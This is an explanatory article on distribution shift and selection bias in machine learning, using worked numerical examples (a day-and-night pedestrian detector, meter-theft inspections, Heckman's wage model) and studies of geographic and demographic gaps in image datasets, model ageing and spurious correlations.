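# How biased training data leads to failures of deployed machine-learning systems, from self-driving cars to demographic fairness

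## What are selection bias and distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it processes in use. Selection bias is distribution shift that arises because some cases were more likely than others to enter the training data, which therefore misrepresents the target population, the cases on which people will use the system. For example, a pedestrian detector has both problems if a company trains it on street footage filmed mainly on sunny afternoons and then sells it to drivers in a northern winter.

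Most of the systems in question come from supervised learning. A developer gathers examples, each of them a pair: an input X, such as a photograph, and a label Y, the right answer for that input, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A training procedure then adjusts a model f until its output f(X) comes close to Y on those examples. A loss function ℓ measures how far off each output is. Over n examples the average loss is

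(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

which statisticians call the empirical risk. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest value of this average, and its name is accordingly empirical risk minimisation.

A developer wants a model with low risk, which is the expected loss over every pair of input and label that the world might produce. Low loss on old photographs is of little use in itself. Because the risk can't be measured directly, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the empirical risk, the average loss on the training examples, as a practical substitute. For any one model fixed in advance, this average is close to the risk if the sample is large, the training examples are independent draws from the joint distribution P(X,Y), which describes how often each combination of input and label occurs, and the cases in use come from the same distribution. The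 usual test of a finished model on examples held back from training relies on the same assumption, since examples held back from a collection have the same gaps as the collection.

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, observed that textbook methods take the two distributions to be identical, while probably any analysis of real-world data breaks the assumption somewhere. (Writers in this field often say "test distribution" for the data met in use, which is easy to confuse with the held-back test set.)

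No method can correct for distribution shift without some limit on how the world may differ from the training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same but the labels swap, so that every cat is now called a dog and every dog a cat. Someone who sees only the new photographs cannot detect the change. Researchers therefore study restricted kinds of shift, in which one part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) changes and another part stays fixed.

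### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

Here P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input. P(Y) is the frequency of each label, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs that have a given label.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues uses the example of lung cancer risk given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. Storkey points out that a model that had P(Y|X) exactly right would need no correction. Covariate shift causes problems because real models are approximations, and an approximation that is good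 on the common training inputs can be poor elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August, on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still runs it in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same in January but is more common, so the right prediction for an individual patient changes. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing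 patient has it with a probability of about 0.8%. When 5% do, the probability is about 30%, and a model that still assumes August's frequency will underestimate the patient's risk.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input should get a different label. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives as examples the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise. P(Y|X) also changed in the pneumonia example, but only because the disease spread, whereas in concept shift the link between input and label itself changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of these three shifts to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

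In subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of K groups, each with its own distribution Pₖ(X,Y), and only the groups' proportions change, from α₁, …, α_K in training to β₁, …, β_K in use. A clinic has this problem if it trains a model on many adults and a few children, then opens a children's ward. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, reports that a model classifying land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, though the training data contained both. For a user who works mostly with African images, the model is much less accurate than its overall average suggests.

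Whether covariate shift or label shift fits a problem depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Both can hold at once if the input completely determines the label. Real changes may not fit any of these categories, and a shift in which both factors change at once is far harder to handle.

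### Two causes and many names

The four definitions describe the form of a shift but not its cause. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) provide the framework for causes that much of the later literature uses. They identify sample selection bias and non-stationary environments as the most important causes.

Sample selection bias is a systematic flaw in collecting or labeling data that makes some members of the population more likely than others to enter the training set. Social scientists, for example, survey students at their own university and leave out prisoners because students are easier to reach. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a more serious case that its authors encountered. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men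 of the same age, so it asked university students to donate blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could easily have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity and alcohol consumption. Those differences would not help it diagnose real patients, and the authors thought conventional methods were unlikely to correct the data.

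A non-stationary environment is a setting whose data distribution changes over time or from place to place. A shop's recommendation system trained in December keeps suggesting Santa hats after Christmas. Land-cover software trained on one season's satellite images is then used in another season, or in a region with different terrain. The problem is harder for spam filters, because spammers study what gets through and rewrite their messages accordingly.

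Selection and the passage of time can each change the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. With selection, the kind of shift depends on how cases were chosen. The distinction between the two causes matters more for the remedy. Better sampling can correct selection bias, at least in principle, but even a perfect sample of last year's traffic can't capture what has changed since.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained of this in 2012, citing one published definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same. They recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the two joint distributions, which most authors now call distribution shift. Yet *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) reserves "dataset shift" for cases in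 which both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", and concept shift is also called "concept drift" or "conditional shift". *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of change over time, also calls covariate shift "virtual drift".

Synonyms are a nuisance, but some of the conflicts are substantive:

- "Selection bias" is another name for covariate shift in the paper by Lipton and colleagues, a usage that Moreno-Torres and colleagues reject because it confuses a cause with one of its possible effects. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, limit the term to selection on the inputs. The broader sense also covers selection that depends on the label.
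- "Subpopulation shift" in the work of Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, means that whole groups are missing from training: a model learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians. Koh and colleagues call that situation domain generalisation and reserve "subpopulation shift" for groups that were present in other proportions.
- "Label shift" in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) comes with P(Y|X) held fixed, where the usual definition fixes P(X|Y). The two are not interchangeable. If P(Y|X) is fixed and the label frequencies still move, the inputs must have moved, and that is covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues made the same slip in their concluding summary, after giving the correct version in their formal definition.

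### A detector by day and by night

A small invented example puts numbers on the problem. A company trains and tests a pedestrian detector on images of which 90% show daytime and 10% night. On the road the split turns out to be 60% day and 40% night. The miss rate, the share of pedestrians present that the detector fails to detect, is 5% by day and 20% by night. With one pedestrian to an image, the overall miss rates are

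- in the company's test: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- on the road: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

The detector misses 110 of every 1,000 pedestrians, while the company expected it to miss 65. The detector has not changed, and it is no worse at night than it was in the test. The gap of 4.5 percentage points equals the 30-point rise in the share of night images multiplied by the 15-point difference between the day and night miss rates. If either figure were zero, the test result would have matched the miss rate in use.

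This is subpopulation shift, with day and night as the groups. It is also covariate shift, because the mix of images changes but the correct label for each image does not. Either of the two causes above could explain it. The camera crew may have worked only office hours, or the test may have matched conditions in the summer, when the company ran it, and the days have since grown shorter. The company could have avoided the surprise by publishing the two miss rates separately, or by weighting its test images to match the mix of day and night on the road.

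The calculation doesn't explain the 20%. The detector may have been trained on too few night images, or darkness may hide people from any camera. In the second case, a detector trained on equal numbers of day and night images would still do worse at night. Only an experiment that varies the training data can distinguish between these explanations. The 11% also holds only if nights on the road resemble nights in the test. If the company filmed on lit city streets and its customers drive on unlit country roads, the road figure could be well above 11%.

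Missed pedestrians are only one kind of error. Take 10,000 patches cut from road images, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian, and suppose that the detector raises 90 false alarms on the rest:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the patch | 890 | 90 | 980 |
| Detector does not flag it | 110 | 8,910 | 9,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the system wrongly flags, here 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are false alarms, here 90 out of 980, or about 9%. People often mix up the last two rates, which count the same 90 mistakes against different totals.

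These rates also behave differently when conditions change. If the detector is moved to a motorway where only 100 patches in 10,000 contain a pedestrian, but pedestrians and empty road look the same as before, the change is pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove that the chance of each output for a given true label then stays the same, so the miss rate remains 11% and the false positive rate 1%. But the detector now finds 89 pedestrians and raises 99 false alarms, so the false discovery rate rises from 9% to 53%. The same arithmetic applies to a score that selects welfare claimants for fraud investigation. Where fraud is rare, most of the people selected can be innocent even with a false positive rate of 1%.

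### Three things called bias

People use "bias" to mean unrepresentative data, wrong labels or unequal error rates. The company's collection is unrepresentative even if every label is correct, because night images make up 10% of it, compared with 40% on the road.

Wrong labels are a separate problem from selection bias, and even a perfectly representative sample can contain many of them. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, discusses slurs that members of a minority have reclaimed for use among themselves. An annotator who does not know who is speaking may be unable to tell whether such a message is abusive. Collecting more such messages does not solve this problem if the same annotators label them with no more context.

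Unequal error rates are a property of the finished system, such as a 5% error rate by day and 20% by night, or different rates for men and women. Unrepresentative data can cause them, and Koh and colleagues note that standard models often perform poorly on demographic groups with few training examples. But unequal error rates don't prove that the data were unrepresentative, because a gap can persist in balanced data if one group's cases are harder. Equal error rates don't prove that the data were balanced either, since the task may be easy enough for the system to do equally well on every group.

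Wrong labels can even hide a performance gap. Suppose the night test images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector misses 20 of them. If the annotators also overlooked 10 of those 20 in the dark, the test has only 90 labelled pedestrians and 10 recorded misses, so the company measures a night miss rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%.

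## How do training data come to differ from the world a system meets?

Distribution shift has two main causes, selection and change in the world, which usually act together. They need separate treatment because a statistician can write down the rules of selection exactly, while change can take almost any form.

### The selection variable

Statisticians describe selection with a variable S, which is 1 for a case that enters the training data and 0 for a case that does not. Every case in the target population has an input X, a label Y and a value of S, but the developer has only the cases with S = 1. A model fitted to them estimates P(Y|X, S=1), when the developer wants P(Y|X). Bayes' rule connects the two:

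P(Y|X, S=1) = P(Y|X) × P(S=1|X,Y) / P(S=1|X).

The fraction compares the chance that a case with a given input and label enters the data with the overall chance for cases with that input. Where it equals 1, the data show the right relation between input and label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish four possibilities.

S may depend on neither X nor Y, as when a company keeps every tenth recording regardless of content. The fraction is then 1, the mix of inputs is also right, and the only harm is a smaller sample. Statisticians call the absent cases "missing completely at random".

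S may depend on X alone, a case with the confusingly similar name "missing at random". A camera crew that works office hours films few night scenes, but at any given hour it is no more likely to film a street with a pedestrian than an empty one. P(S=1|X,Y) then equals P(S=1|X), so the fraction is still 1 and P(Y|X) is unchanged. But the distribution of inputs becomes P(X) × P(S=1|X) / P(S=1), a change called covariate shift.

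S may depend on Y alone. A bank might keep every fraudulent payment but only one honest payment in ten, because honest ones are plentiful and cost money to store. The distribution of payments within each class stays the same, so this is label shift, but P(Y|X) changes. The selection multiplies the odds of fraud by 10 for every input. A payment with a true risk of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, appears in the data with odds of 10 to 99, a risk of about 9%. Because the factor is the same for every payment, the ranking of payments by risk stays correct, and anyone who knows the factor can divide the odds by it to recover the true risk.

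Selection is difficult to handle when it depends on both the features and the label. Suppose an electricity company is looking for customers who tamper with their meters, and it has 1,000 customers in each of two districts. In district A, it inspects 10% of customers at random. In district B, it follows tip-offs, which lead it to inspect 80% of the customers who tamper and 10% of those who don't.

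| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves among 1,000 customers | 100 | 50 |
| True theft rate | 10% | 5% |
| Thieves inspected | 10 | 40 |
| Honest customers inspected | 90 | 95 |
| Theft rate in the inspection data | 10% | 30% |

Theft is twice as common in district A as in district B, but in the company's data it is three times as common in B. A model with the district as its only input would send technicians to the wrong district, and more inspections under the same rules would only confirm the error.

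Whether cases are selected on the label depends on what the input includes. If the company records the tip-offs and adds them to the model's inputs, then inspection in district B depends only on the input, and the 30% is correct for customers with a tip-off. The data contain no examples of the other 865 customers in B, 10 of whom are thieves. This situation, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call censorship, arises when a fixed rule decides which cases enter the data, so that P(S=1|X) is zero for some inputs.

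### Heckman's wages

The best-known analysis of selection is by the economist James Heckman, who published it in *Econometrica* in 1979 after a working paper, *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977). An economist might want to know what a woman with a given education and work history could earn. But surveys record wages only for women who have jobs, and a woman takes a job only if it pays more than her time at home is worth to her. Whether a survey records a woman's wage therefore depends partly on how high that wage would be.

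Heckman wrote this as two equations. A woman's wage is X₁β₁ + U₁, where X₁ holds the measured influences on wages, β₁ their effects, and U₁ everything unmeasured. She works if X₂β₂ + U₂ is above zero, where X₂ and U₂ are the measured and unmeasured influences on that decision. Among women who work, the average wage is then

X₁β₁ + E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂).

The economist wants to estimate the first term. The second is the average of the unmeasured influences on wages among the women who chose to work. It is zero if U₁ and U₂ are independent. If they are related, it generally varies with X₂, and an ordinary regression leaves it out. Heckman thus turned a problem of missing data into one economists already understood, a variable missing from a regression. He also devised a way to estimate that variable and add it to the regression.

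For this reason, a variable that affects only the decision to work can seem to affect wages. Suppose mothers and childless women receive the same job offers, half at $10 an hour and half at $20, but childcare costs lead mothers to refuse anything under $15. Working mothers then earn $20 an hour on average and working childless women earn $15, even though their offers were the same. The bias runs the opposite way under other relationships between U₁ and U₂, and Heckman warned that lower recorded wages among mothers are not necessarily evidence of discrimination against them.

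When Heckman applied the method to a 1967 survey of American women aged 30 to 44, he found that selection affected estimates of how much women worked but saw little sign that it affected estimates of their hourly wages. A selection rule that clearly depends on the label may still do little harm, and measuring that harm requires data or an experiment.

Heckman also pointed out that analysts create selection themselves. Economists who followed married women over several years often kept only those whose families stayed intact, which has the same statistical effect as the women's own choices.

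### How cases get in

Training data can differ from the world because they were drawn from lists that were easy to obtain, a problem older than machine learning. Before the American presidential election of 1936, the magazine *The Literary Digest* posted questionnaires to 10 million people listed in telephone directories and car registrations. It received 2.4 million answers and predicted the wrong winner. Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017) use the poll as an example of biased data in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, because households with a phone or a car were not typical in 1936. A second selection problem was that about three quarters of the recipients did not reply. George Gallup's far smaller but more representative poll predicted the correct winner.

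Glauner and colleagues studied electricity theft at a Brazilian company with 3.6 million customers. The company had inspected about 620,000 of them at least once and the other 3 million never. To measure how much the two groups differed, the researchers trained decision trees to tell them apart, and scored the trees on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Trees using only location scored 0.22, those using only the type of customer 0.16, and those using only the supply voltage 0.07. Using all six features together raised the score to 0.27. Inspectors had therefore concentrated on certain areas. Weather may be one reason, because electricity use swings over the year in a town with strong seasons, and the swings trigger inspections. The scores compare only customers' features, so they do not measure whether inspectors also picked out thieves within an area, as the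 technicians in district B did.

Medical training data depend on which hospitals contribute. In *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note that X-rays and scans often come from only one or a few sites, which limits the range of places and ethnic groups represented. They add that Black and Hispanic patients in American emergency departments sometimes receive lower-quality and less advanced imaging than other patients with similar symptoms. A dataset can therefore include the right number of patients from each group but still have worse images for some groups.

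Lenders face a stricter limit because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Such selective labels cause further problems when a model makes the next round of decisions.

A self-driving car company's training data depend on where its test fleet drives and which recordings it keeps. The fleet records far more than the company can label, so engineers might save only the minutes around a hard stop or a moment when the safety driver took over. This rule usefully favours difficult scenes, but it misses errors that cause neither event. For example, if the software overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement and nothing happens, the recording isn't saved.

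Permission also limits which pictures a dataset includes. Open Images, a Google collection of about 9 million photographs, contains only pictures whose owners chose to let strangers reuse them under a Creative Commons licence. A collection of faces from volunteers leaves out everyone who declined, while one drawn from news photographs includes few people who are not famous.

### Why a held-out test misses the fault

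Examples held back for testing also have S = 1, so the test doesn't measure the loss on any other cases. In the electricity example, a model trained on most of the inspections would predict a theft rate of 30% in district B. The remaining inspections would also show 30%, so the model would pass the test even though the true rate is 5%. A larger test set drawn the same way would not reveal the error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the rate among inspected cases.

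To find selection bias, researchers have to collect test cases by a different rule from the one used for the training data. They have done so repeatedly for photographs of everyday objects, so selection by geography is one of the better documented forms.

### Where the pictures come from

Most of the early evidence concerns Open Images and ImageNet, a collection that developers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, traced about 2 million Open Images photographs to a country. More than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. Of the ImageNet pictures they could trace, about 45% came from the United States. China supplied roughly 1% of each collection and India roughly 2%, although the two countries have more than a third of the world's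 people. The traceable pictures may not be typical of the rest, but that would not easily explain such a large imbalance.

The team then asked volunteers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own community that matched certain labels. Two classifiers, one trained on each collection, gave the right label a much lower probability for the volunteers' pictures of bridegrooms than for those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier tended to label Indian grooms as chain mail. The test probably understates the difficulty, because the volunteers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and so favours pictures that software can already recognise.

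In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested commercial recognition services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and a sixth system trained on public data. The test pictures came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's income. An answer counted as correct if any of the system's top five guesses matched the object. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower in homes with less than $50 a month than in homes with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal as food.

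DeVries and colleagues proposed two causes in the training data: the geography of the image collections and the language used to build them. Developers usually build a collection by searching the web for a list of English words, which misses photographs tagged in other languages. A search for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures from the same search in English. Both explanations are plausible, but the study compared finished systems and did not retrain any on other pictures, so it could not show how much of the gap either cause explains.

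Part of the gap came from how the test pictures were labelled. Dollar Street files objects by their purpose, so a clay pot for keeping food cool can appear under "refrigerator". Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the collection in *Culture Affordance Atlas* and found that on average 38% of the pictures in a category did not show the object that the category names. One "toothpaste" picture, from Malawi, shows charcoal, which people there use to clean their teeth. Studies that use the original labels count a system as wrong if it fails to call this charcoal "toothpaste", though that is not much of a mistake. The researchers then gave CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text, descriptions of what each object is for instead of its original label, and the gap between rich and poor households shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

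Selection also happens when dataset builders choose the list of labels. Nwatu and colleagues checked whether the official categories of well-known datasets included the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled collection, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 8 of them, and the 80 categories of COCO, another standard dataset, include 2.

Newer models learn from billions of captioned pictures that software copies from the web, but the imbalance remains. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three such collections, Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They took English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a beach, and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures they could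 place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82) but only weakly with its population. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, which supports the idea that the choice of language strongly affects which countries the pictures come from.

More than half of the captions, including over 80% of those for kitchens, named no place, so those photographs could have come from anywhere. The percentages describe only the captions that mention a location, and people may be more likely to mention one when a scene seems foreign to them.

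#### An experiment on the filter

These surveys leave open whether the selection causes the errors. The strongest evidence comes from Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, at Google DeepMind, who varied the selection rule and held the rest constant. Developers commonly discard web pictures without English captions. The researchers trained models of the same design, each on 10 billion picture-caption pairs, with three versions of the data: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times to check that differences were not due to chance. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

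| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |

The English-only model scored higher on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, but lower on both worldwide tests. It tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. A developer who chose between these models by ImageNet accuracy, a common measure, would have picked the one that does worse for much of the world.

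On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly classified 29.9% of pictures from the poorest group of households and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data the gap was 27.4 points, so the filter caused only about 5 points of the disparity. People with little money post fewer pictures, so the worldwide web also underrepresents them, and the mismatched labels in Dollar Street inflate the gap for any model. Without translation, worldwide data barely improved the Dollar Street result, perhaps because the same amount of training had to cover many languages.

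Filters for quality can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to keep the image-caption pairs that matched best. A model trained on these pairs did better on Western tests than one trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size, but worse on tests of cultural diversity. A second filter, which the team trained on its own web data, also reduced diversity, so the problem is not unique to CLIP.

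The same researchers compared collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. The smaller two were random samples of the largest, so in the terms above S was independent of everything and all three had the same composition. They concluded that scale reduces disparities between groups, but on Dollar Street their figures support this only for the smallest model, where the income gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points. In the largest model, the gap barely changed, from 32.2 to 32.1 points, with a hundred times as much data collected by the same rule.

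Recent tests built around underrepresented places still find large failures. For *Afri-MCQA* (2026), native speakers wrote 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about the cultures of 12 African countries, in English and 15 African languages. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, got almost none of the open-ended picture questions right when the questions were in an African language or spoken. The models also did much worse in African languages than in English on control questions that needed no cultural knowledge. Weak language skills therefore explain some of the failure, so the scores cannot be used to measure what the models' training pictures lacked.

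### When the world changes

A sample selected from the target population can leave out some kinds of cases, but it cannot contain any that the population lacks. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use this condition to distinguish selection from other causes of shift. When the world changes after data are collected, the data can both lack new kinds of cases and contain old ones that no longer occur. Street footage from 2010, for example, shows telephone boxes that have since gone but no rental e-scooters, which did not yet exist.

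The simplest kind of change is a move to a new place. For a company that advertises by post, the share of likely buyers may differ between cities, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have different scanners and older patients than the hospital that supplied the data. Conditions also change over time. Seasonal changes recur, so a full year of data covers much of their effect, but a shock such as a new disease may resemble nothing in the records.

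Economic changes can cause several kinds of shift in lending data. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* that rising wages change the mix of applicants' incomes, which is covariate shift. A change in interest rates can make the same borrower more or less likely to default, which is concept shift.

Like spammers, fraudsters and network intruders adapt to detectors, so a detector that works well can become outdated sooner. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an adversary can cause any of the kinds of shift.

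Ordinary tests miss changes over time, much as they miss selection. Qian and colleagues criticise credit-scoring research for mixing loans from different years and then splitting them at random. A model tested this way has learned from loans made after the ones it has to predict, so its results look better than they would in practice. Researchers often had no choice, because the older public credit datasets had no dates. Data from Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans between individuals, include dates, so researchers can run a fairer test by training a model on earlier loans and having it predict later ones.

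Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, did this on a larger scale. They used 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and four common types of model, from a linear regression to a neural network. They trained each model on a stretch of past data, left it unchanged, and measured its error at many later dates. Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. Different types of model also aged differently on the same data. The 91% figure doesn't measure how large the declines were, and a model retrained every month would be less exposed to them.

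Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the weeks before and after COVID-19 arrived. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals postponed planned operations, yet daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

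Staff thus had to handle far more warnings at a very bad time, though nobody had changed the model. It is less clear how many of the extra warnings were wrong. The patients who remained were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, so some of the increase was probably justified. But COVID-19 also causes fever and rapid breathing in patients without sepsis, which could set off false alarms. Alert counts alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. Researchers would need a diagnosis for each patient, including those the model did not flag.

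## Why does a model do worse on cases it saw little of, and does more data help?

A pedestrian detector may miss more people at night because its training data had too few night images, but there could be other reasons. A shortage of images can cause errors in several ways, and collecting more data fixes only some of them.

### One rule for two groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If a model has to use one rule for two groups that need different rules, the rule with the lowest average loss usually suits the larger group.

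Suppose a blood test indicates a disease at readings above 50 in group A and above 40 in group B. A clinic has records of 900 patients from A and 100 from B. In each group, 10% of patients have readings between 40 and 45, and another 10% have readings between 45 and 50. The model's only adjustable number is the threshold above which it predicts disease.

| Threshold | Errors among 900 in A | Errors among 100 in B | Overall error rate |
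|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 180 | 0 | 18% |
| 45 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 2% |

Training sets the threshold at 50. The model then classifies everyone in A correctly but misclassifies 20% of B, all of them sick people it labels healthy. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would lead to the same threshold. Equal numbers would not solve the problem either, because with 500 patients from each group, all three thresholds produce 100 errors and the average loss does not favor any of them. The clinic needs a model with a separate threshold for each group, which would make no errors on these records.

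A model can be more accurate for the larger group even when one rule is right for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a regression whose inputs contain random measurement error. This error flattens the fitted line, which ends up closer to the truth for the group with more data.

### Few examples, noisy estimates

The drawback of separate thresholds is that the clinic has to estimate the one for B from only 100 patients. An estimate from a small sample depends heavily on which patients happen to be in the sample. If the true rate of a disease is 20%, an estimate from 25 patients is typically off by about 8 percentage points, and an estimate from 2,500 patients by about 0.8. The typical error is √(p(1−p)/n) for a rate p and n patients, so a hundred times as many patients make the estimate only ten times as precise.

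Groups that have something in common can share data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work through a linear model in which d inputs have the same effect in two groups, but one group's outcomes are higher by a constant amount. If v is the random variation in the outcomes, the expected squared error for a group is

v × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of the order of d/n),

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. Every example helps to estimate the shared effects, while only the group's own examples help to estimate its constant. With 10 examples, the second term adds 10% to the error that would remain anyway. With 1,000 examples it adds 0.1%.

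Developers therefore have to choose between a shared model that may fit the small group badly and a separate model trained on little data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that using a separate model for each group raised error rates in both, because neither model could learn from the other group's cases. Rolf and colleagues found that including group membership as a model input can also increase errors for a group with few examples.

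### Birds and backgrounds

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. Researchers often study it with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to decide whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. The designers pasted most of the birds onto a matching background, so that the training set contains

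| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these pictures, and background is easier to recognise than the differences between a gull and a crow. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), an ordinarily trained network was right on 98.1% of test pictures, weighted to match the training mix, but on only 70.7% in the worst of the four groups. Waterbirds on land make up just 1.2% of the training mix, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still average 98.8%.

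A network can fit the rare cases in its training data and still fail on new ones. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), a model trained in the ordinary way reached perfect accuracy on all four groups of training pictures but still failed on new pictures of waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise the 56 such pictures in the training set by their incidental details, which don't help it classify new ones.

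Larger models can do worse on rare groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged networks well past the size at which they made no training errors. Average test error fell, but error on the minority groups rose. Their analysis of a simpler, linear model suggests that this happens because training tends towards solutions that memorise fewer examples, and a model that relies on the background has to memorise only the exceptions. Discarding pictures from the majority groups lowered the minority error in these large models, but giving the minority pictures more weight did not.

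An ordinary held-out test gives developers no reason to check whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. A bird classifier that uses the background, for example, scores better as long as the test photos pair birds with backgrounds the way the training photos did. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and achieving low test loss on data like the training data.

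A dataset can contain plenty of women but few or no sick women, and counting each group alone can miss such scarce combinations. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment on detecting artery disease in photoacoustic images, which use light and ultrasound. The researchers varied how much more common the disease was among men than among women in the training data, up to a set in which every sick patient was a man. They attribute the resulting sex bias to models that used a patient's sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

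### Where there are no examples

Suppose someone removes the 240 mismatched pictures from Waterbirds. A model that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background would then both be right on every training picture and every held-out picture. The data would give no reason to prefer either model, even though they would label every duck on a lawn differently.

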